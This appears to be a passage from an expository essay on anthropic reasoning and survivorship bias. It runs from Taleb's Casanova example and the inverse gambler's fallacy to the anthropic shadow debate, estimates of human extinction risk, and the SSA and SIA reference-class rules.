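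The comparison is weak because it sets merely possible universes beside real adventurers. We have plenty of evidence, apart from Casanova's survival, that other adventurers took risks and were ruined. Bostrom points out that other universes make it likely that some universe suits life only if they actually exist. Since nobody has seen them, the question is whether our own universe's fitness for life is a reason to believe in them.

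Hacking (1987), in *The inverse gambler's fallacy*, argued that at least one version of this inference is a mistake. A gambler walks into a room just as someone is about to roll a pair of dice. The roll is a double six, and he concludes that there have probably been many rolls already that night. But this roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many came before it. Hacking's remedy was to explain the most specific fact we know. If John, an excellent swimmer, drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane is ravaging the Gulf of Mexico, it is true that he drowned in one place or the other. The hurricane would be a good explanation of a drowning in the Gulf, but it doesn't explain why John drowned in Lake Ontario.

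Hacking made the charge against a theory of universes that follow one another in an endless series. As *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* recounts, Roger White later extended it to every kind of multiverse. White accepts that many universes make it more probable that some universe permits life, but denies that they make it more probable that this one does. By the same reasoning, a large number of adventurers explains why someone escaped ten times, but not why Casanova did, since his own chance was 1 in 1,024 no matter how many others tried.

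Leslie, McGrath and Whitaker each replied to Hacking in 1988 that his story leaves out the selection. Suppose the gambler has to wait outside and may come in only when someone rolls a double six. His chance of getting in is 1 in 36 if there is to be just one roll, and about 94 per cent if there are to be a hundred. Once he is inside, he therefore has reason to think there have been many rolls. Casanova's reader is in the same position because only the survivors' books reach him, so Taleb is right that a large cohort should remove the reader's surprise. The friend, by contrast, has been in the room from the start, watching a single pair of dice.

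It is less obvious that we were ever waiting outside, because if our universe had not suited life, we would not have been somewhere else waiting for one that did. Bostrom still thinks White's argument fails. Suppose we learn only that some universe permits life, which White agrees is evidence for many universes. If learning that it is ours cancels that evidence, then learning that it was one of the others would have to strengthen it. Bostrom sees no reason why a universe that permits life should be weaker evidence because it is ours. We do know that we live in it, but we could not have known that unless it permitted life. He adds that universes may have a common origin, in which case we could learn about the others from ours, much as Casanova's friend learned something about everyone's risks from his escapes.

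The dispute goes on. In *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, Friederich (2018) considers two similar problems in which the inference to many cases looks reasonable at first sight.

Taleb can answer Casanova without winning this dispute. He already knows there were many adventurers and doesn't infer it from Casanova's survival, so he does not commit Hacking's fallacy. White is right that their number doesn't change Casanova's own chance of surviving by luck, but it does change how probable it was, before any of the dangers, that destiny would single him out. Bostrom compares a lottery of a billion tickets with three lotteries of a thousand tickets each. A given person has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning the first, and the same chance of winning all three of the others. Yet nobody is surprised when someone wins the big lottery, while a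 triple winner makes us suspect cheating. Someone had to win the big lottery, and we had no reason to expect that a cheat would favour this ticket-holder over the rest.

Suppose that Casanova's star exists and protects exactly one of the 10,240 adventurers, while the others face the usual even odds in each danger. The protected man survives all ten dangers, but so do about ten others by luck. Each survivor has the same record and may well believe in his star, but has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being the protected man. If only 100 men had set out, a survivor could be about 91 per cent sure that the star was his. A larger crowd therefore gives a survivor less reason to believe in a star that protects only one man. It does not weaken the case for charm, because a larger crowd would include more charming men.

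## Whether human survival hides the risk of extinction

Taleb extends the Casanova argument from adventurers to the whole human race, writing that "we are the surviving Casanovas". He divides histories into rosy ones and bleak ones, which end in extinction. Anyone alive to write about history must therefore have had a rosy one, without an epidemic or meteorite that wiped out the species. Other species were less lucky, and he notes that risk-taking drove many of them towards extinction.

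Taleb's main example is the bubonic plague. People use theories about its intensity and models of epidemics to explain why it didn't kill more of us. He answers that if it had killed more, we would not be here to ask, so diseases may have no general tendency to spare humans.

The plague is a poor example. The fourteenth-century Black Death killed perhaps half the people of Europe. If it had killed nine in ten, there would still have been millions of survivors, and their descendants could now be asking why it had not killed more, though Taleb might not be among them. A plague would leave nobody to look back on it only if it killed everyone, or left so few people that they died out. Why the Black Death stopped where it did is an ordinary question about bacteria, fleas and immunity.

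*2 Anthropic Questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a general rule from Taleb's passage. Someone who remembers surviving a car crash should not become more confident of surviving the next one, and should look at other people's crashes instead. This is good advice for drivers because accident records include people who died. We can't apply it to human extinction, because we have no records of other human races that faced the same asteroids and volcanoes as ours.

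### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) expressed this worry mathematically. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars from how often they have happened. But people can't find a catastrophe in their own past that would have left no one to look for it. The paper calls these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow and argues that they lead us to underestimate the risk. The term also refers to the underestimate itself.

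In the model, P is the chance that a catastrophe strikes in a given period, and Q is the chance that observers survive it. Suppose P is 0.5, Q is 0.1, and there are 2,000 planets. A catastrophe strikes 1,000 of them, and observers survive on 100 of those. The other 1,000 planets have no catastrophe. Of the 1,100 planets that still have observers, only 100, or 1 in 11, have had a catastrophe. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

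In general, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe behind them is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing P by that share gives the overconfidence factor, (1 − P + PQ)/Q. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already used the same figures for an eruption as large as Toba's, in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, or slightly larger. He assumed an even chance of one such eruption in each million years of human evolution.

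The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore concluded that, for events certain to wipe out humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". If they are right, we cannot infer how often such events occur from the four billion years that life has existed on Earth.

### Estimates designed to avoid the bias

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that avoided this problem. Some people feared that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, or set off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. An earlier report had answered that natural cosmic-ray collisions would almost certainly have caused any such disaster already. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that we would find ourselves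 on an intact planet however common such disasters were.

They began with objects whose destruction would have left us alive, such as the other planets from Mercury to Neptune, none of which has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years. This doesn't help with vacuum decay, which we would see only at the moment it killed us, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to produce observers on a planet that formed so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. If catastrophes came less than 2.5 billion years apart on average, under 5 per cent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. At an average of 1.1 billion years, the figure would be 0.1 per cent. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that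 such catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) objected that the reasoning works only for catastrophes that would prevent a planet from forming as readily as they would destroy it afterwards. Hostile robots, one of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, would more probably attack existing planets. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not a planet had formed there.

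Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's record of survival to limit estimates of the natural extinction rate, then tested that record for bias. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with a 1 in 14,000 chance of natural extinction each year would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, and a species with a 1 in 87,000 chance each year would have about a one-in-ten chance. They therefore considered the first rate almost certainly too high and the second probably too high. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second rate to 1 in 870,000.

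A long record of survival could mislead us about the risk of extinction if humans needed a long time to become able to study their past. But if extinction usually came quickly, most of the few lineages that acquired language and science would also have done so quickly, and would find a short history behind them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the acquisition of these abilities as a single chance event and found that allowing for this bias changed their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however rare the event was.

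The bias became severe only when they assumed that the transition took a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years. They found that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. Their limits on extinction risk also fit the fossil record. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, and even a generous list of mass extinctions has about one every 30 million years.

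### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that human survival does not bias estimates of extinction risk, so no correction is needed. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to have histories with unusually few catastrophes. But surviving is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose we know q, the chance of surviving an eruption, and want to estimate p, the chance of an eruption in each period. After n periods we find k eruptions in the record, none of them fatal. The probability of that history is

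C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) q^k,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to distribute k eruptions among n periods. The last factor, q^k, is the same whatever p is, so it cannot favour one value of p over another. Without it, the formula is the one for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses. The best estimate of p is therefore k/n, the frequency in the record, however deadly the eruptions are.

Suppose there has been one eruption in eleven periods, and that q is 0.1. We can compare the hypothesis that p is 1 in 11, the observed frequency, with the hypothesis that p is 1 in 2, the observed frequency multiplied by the factor of 5.5. Among worlds that survive all eleven periods, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable if p is 1 in 2. Ćirković and colleagues noticed this effect. But a world is about 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if p is 1 in 11 (39 per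 cent against 0.14 per cent). Taken together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses.

The factor of 5.5 applies when we already know the chance of an eruption. If we knew it was 1 in 2, we should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 past periods, because we know that none of them killed us. But finding eruptions in 1 in 11 periods doesn't imply that the chance is 1 in 2. Thomas compares this mistake to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test for it. A negative result is evidence of health, but someone who was very likely to have the disease beforehand may still have it.

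If every eruption kills everyone, survivors can only ever find a record with no past eruptions. Thomas still thinks that a long record without eruptions should convince them that the risk is low. An estimate of zero is probably too low, since the risk cannot be less than zero, but the same is true if one estimates a coin's chance of heads as zero after it lands tails a thousand times in a row.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* made the same argument two years earlier with a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than expected from the true rate. They can still estimate the rate by counting catastrophes and ignoring the sky, because a blue sky is also more probable when catastrophes are rare. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more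 generally that reasoning about selection works the same way whether or not the things selected are observers.

Thomas also applies his reply to the earlier estimates. In their test for bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that humanity had lasted long enough to produce observers. Thomas objects that this survival is a large part of the evidence. If science needs 200,000 years to develop, then our having it shows that our ancestors survived that long. Including this evidence gives the original limits again, with no correction. Thomas also considers Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect method unnecessary. The fact that vacuum decay has not reached us is enough alone to imply, at 95 per cent confidence, an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with their 2.5 billion.

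### Jack, Jill and the centenarians

The formula will not persuade someone who thinks that we must take our own existence for granted. In reply, Thomas imagines Jack, the latest in a long line of Earthlings, and Jill, his contemporary on Mars, where nothing threatens life. Jill studies the Earth's history and counts the eruptions. She could have found a dead planet, just as Casanova's friend would have known if Casanova had failed, so the anthropic shadow hides none of the Earth's possible histories from her. Thomas thinks she can treat the record like a series of coin tosses, although this depends on a view about chance that not everyone shares.

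If Jack and Jill share everything they know, including that they both exist, their evidence differs only in that one can say "I am Jack" and the other "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why either statement should be more probable at one eruption rate than at another. So if Jill can conclude that eruptions are rare, Jack can too. He could not have observed his own extinction, but his beliefs should depend on the evidence he has, not on the evidence he could have had. The prisoner before the firing squad and the player with two guns can reason in the same way.

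Thomas also explains why the comparison with survivorship bias is tempting. Suppose David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this gives him almost no evidence about the diet, since he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet.

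Humanity doesn't exactly match either group, because nobody picked out the Earth in its youth or searched the galaxy for a planet with survivors. Thomas therefore relies on the example of Jack and Jill to decide which comparison is closer. Taleb's argument assumes that we are like the centenarians David sought out.

### Many planets and the choice of reference class

Jill's reasoning assumes that we should match our beliefs to the known chances, regardless of how many people each outcome would bring into existence. Thomas expects this to be controversial, because fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live. The number of people matters more if there are many inhabited planets. Some of those planets will reach our stage of history whether catastrophes are common or rare, just as the harsh world and the mild world both produced adventurers with ten escapes.

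Philosophers have two main rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if they were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in their reference class, which is the set of observers they might have been. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

The 10,240 adventurers show how much this choice can matter. Suppose that each man counts as a separate observer at every stage he reaches, from before the first danger to after the tenth, and that the mild and harsh worlds were equally probable to begin with. On SIA, a man with ten escapes compares the 3,570 such men in the mild world with the ten in the harsh one, and favours the mild world by 357 to 1, the same odds the friend reached.

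Under SSA, he instead compares the share of observers in each world who have had ten escapes. If his reference class includes every adventurer at every stage, that share is about 1 in 20 in the mild world and 1 in 2,047 in the harsh one, which favours the mild world by about 104 to 1. He learns nothing only if the class is limited to men with ten escapes, since their share is then 100 per cent in both worlds.

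*Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the anthropic shadow argument works only if many planets have observers and the reference class contains only observers at the same point in history as us. The first assumption is reasonable, but it is hard to say what "the same point" means for aliens. It might be 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after they began to use language. The essay also cites Bostrom's view, in *Anthropic Bias*, that a respectable conclusion should not depend heavily on the choice of reference class.

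Trammell and Lukas Finnveden tested the point with numbers in the comments on Rose's (2024) forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, which has the same title as Thomas's paper. Trammell imagined a single planet that lasts at most two years, with one observer in each. The risk of extinction after the first year is equally likely to be 50 or 10 per cent. On both SSA and SIA, the observer in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to about 36 per cent.

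Finnveden replied that the agreement disappears with two planets. SIA still gives 36 per cent, but SSA gives 38.5 per cent, so a slight shadow seemed to remain. He added that Jill's answer would also depend on the rule, so she and Jack would still agree if they used the same rule and the same reference class. Trammell traced the difference between the two rules to the Doomsday argument. In a world that tends to end early, a larger share of observers live in the first year, so SSA makes first-year observers more pessimistic before anything has happened. Surviving then lowers their estimate of the risk in the usual way, but with two planets some of the initial pessimism remains. Finnveden accepted this but still thought that a reference class limited to one period might produce a real shadow. He called such a class "pretty wild" and noted that Ćirković and colleagues had not argued for it.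 A year earlier, Jessica Taylor's LessWrong post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) had argued that SSA does not support an anthropic shadow.

Another commenter, Will Howard, at first thought that the shadow must matter for decisions. He imagined a player who dies if he draws a red ball from a jar. Every player still alive has seen only green balls, so Howard expected them to be overconfident about the next draw. He then wrote a program to simulate the game, found that ordinary updating on the green balls seemed to give the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

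All these examples have observers in every period, but life on Earth existed for nearly four billion years before anyone could observe it. The argument for the anthropic shadow needs no strange reference class for that period, because the class of all observers already excludes planets where life died out before producing any. Someone who accepts SSA with that class, and believes that many planets have life, would learn little from life's survival on Earth before humans appeared. The case for the shadow seems strongest here, although that survival is still evidence under both SIA and Thomas's view of chance.

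In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) take conscious observers as the reference class. They find that, if life has many places to begin, our existence is only weak evidence about the chance of observers arising at any one of them. It rules out only chances so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. Frequent sterilising catastrophes could make the chance low, so this result supports the case for an anthropic shadow, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

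But they also warn that a reference class narrower than the question gives wrong answers. A woman who wants to know what share of British people are Welsh cannot use a class that contains only herself. Similarly, to learn what share of living planets survive, we would have to include life on planets where it died out, even if it was only microbes. Brewer and colleagues allow such classes, since they say a reference class need not involve consciousness. If we include the microbes, survival is evidence of safety again.

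The anthropic shadow argument is also sound on one point about other planets. Ćirković wanted to know whether the Earth's history is typical. If some planets are more dangerous than others, those with observers will tend to be the safer ones. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell agrees that we shouldn't assume other planets are hospitable because ours has been. Each further quiet period is still evidence that the Earth itself is safe. Similarly, a survivor in the unequal cohort could reasonably think he was resilient without concluding that most adventurers were.

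### Dangers without a long record

*Anthropics made easy?* argues that our survival of the Cold War is obviously evidence that it was less dangerous, but such evidence can be weak. Suppose the chance that the Cold War would kill everyone was either 1 in 3 or 1 in 100. Our chance of surviving would have been 67 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, so our survival favours the safer hypothesis by only about 1.5 to 1.

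Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits are much stronger because they rest on 200,000 years of human survival, but they apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished over that time. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. On those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand would end in human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together. We cannot check that figure against the human record, because nobody had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it.
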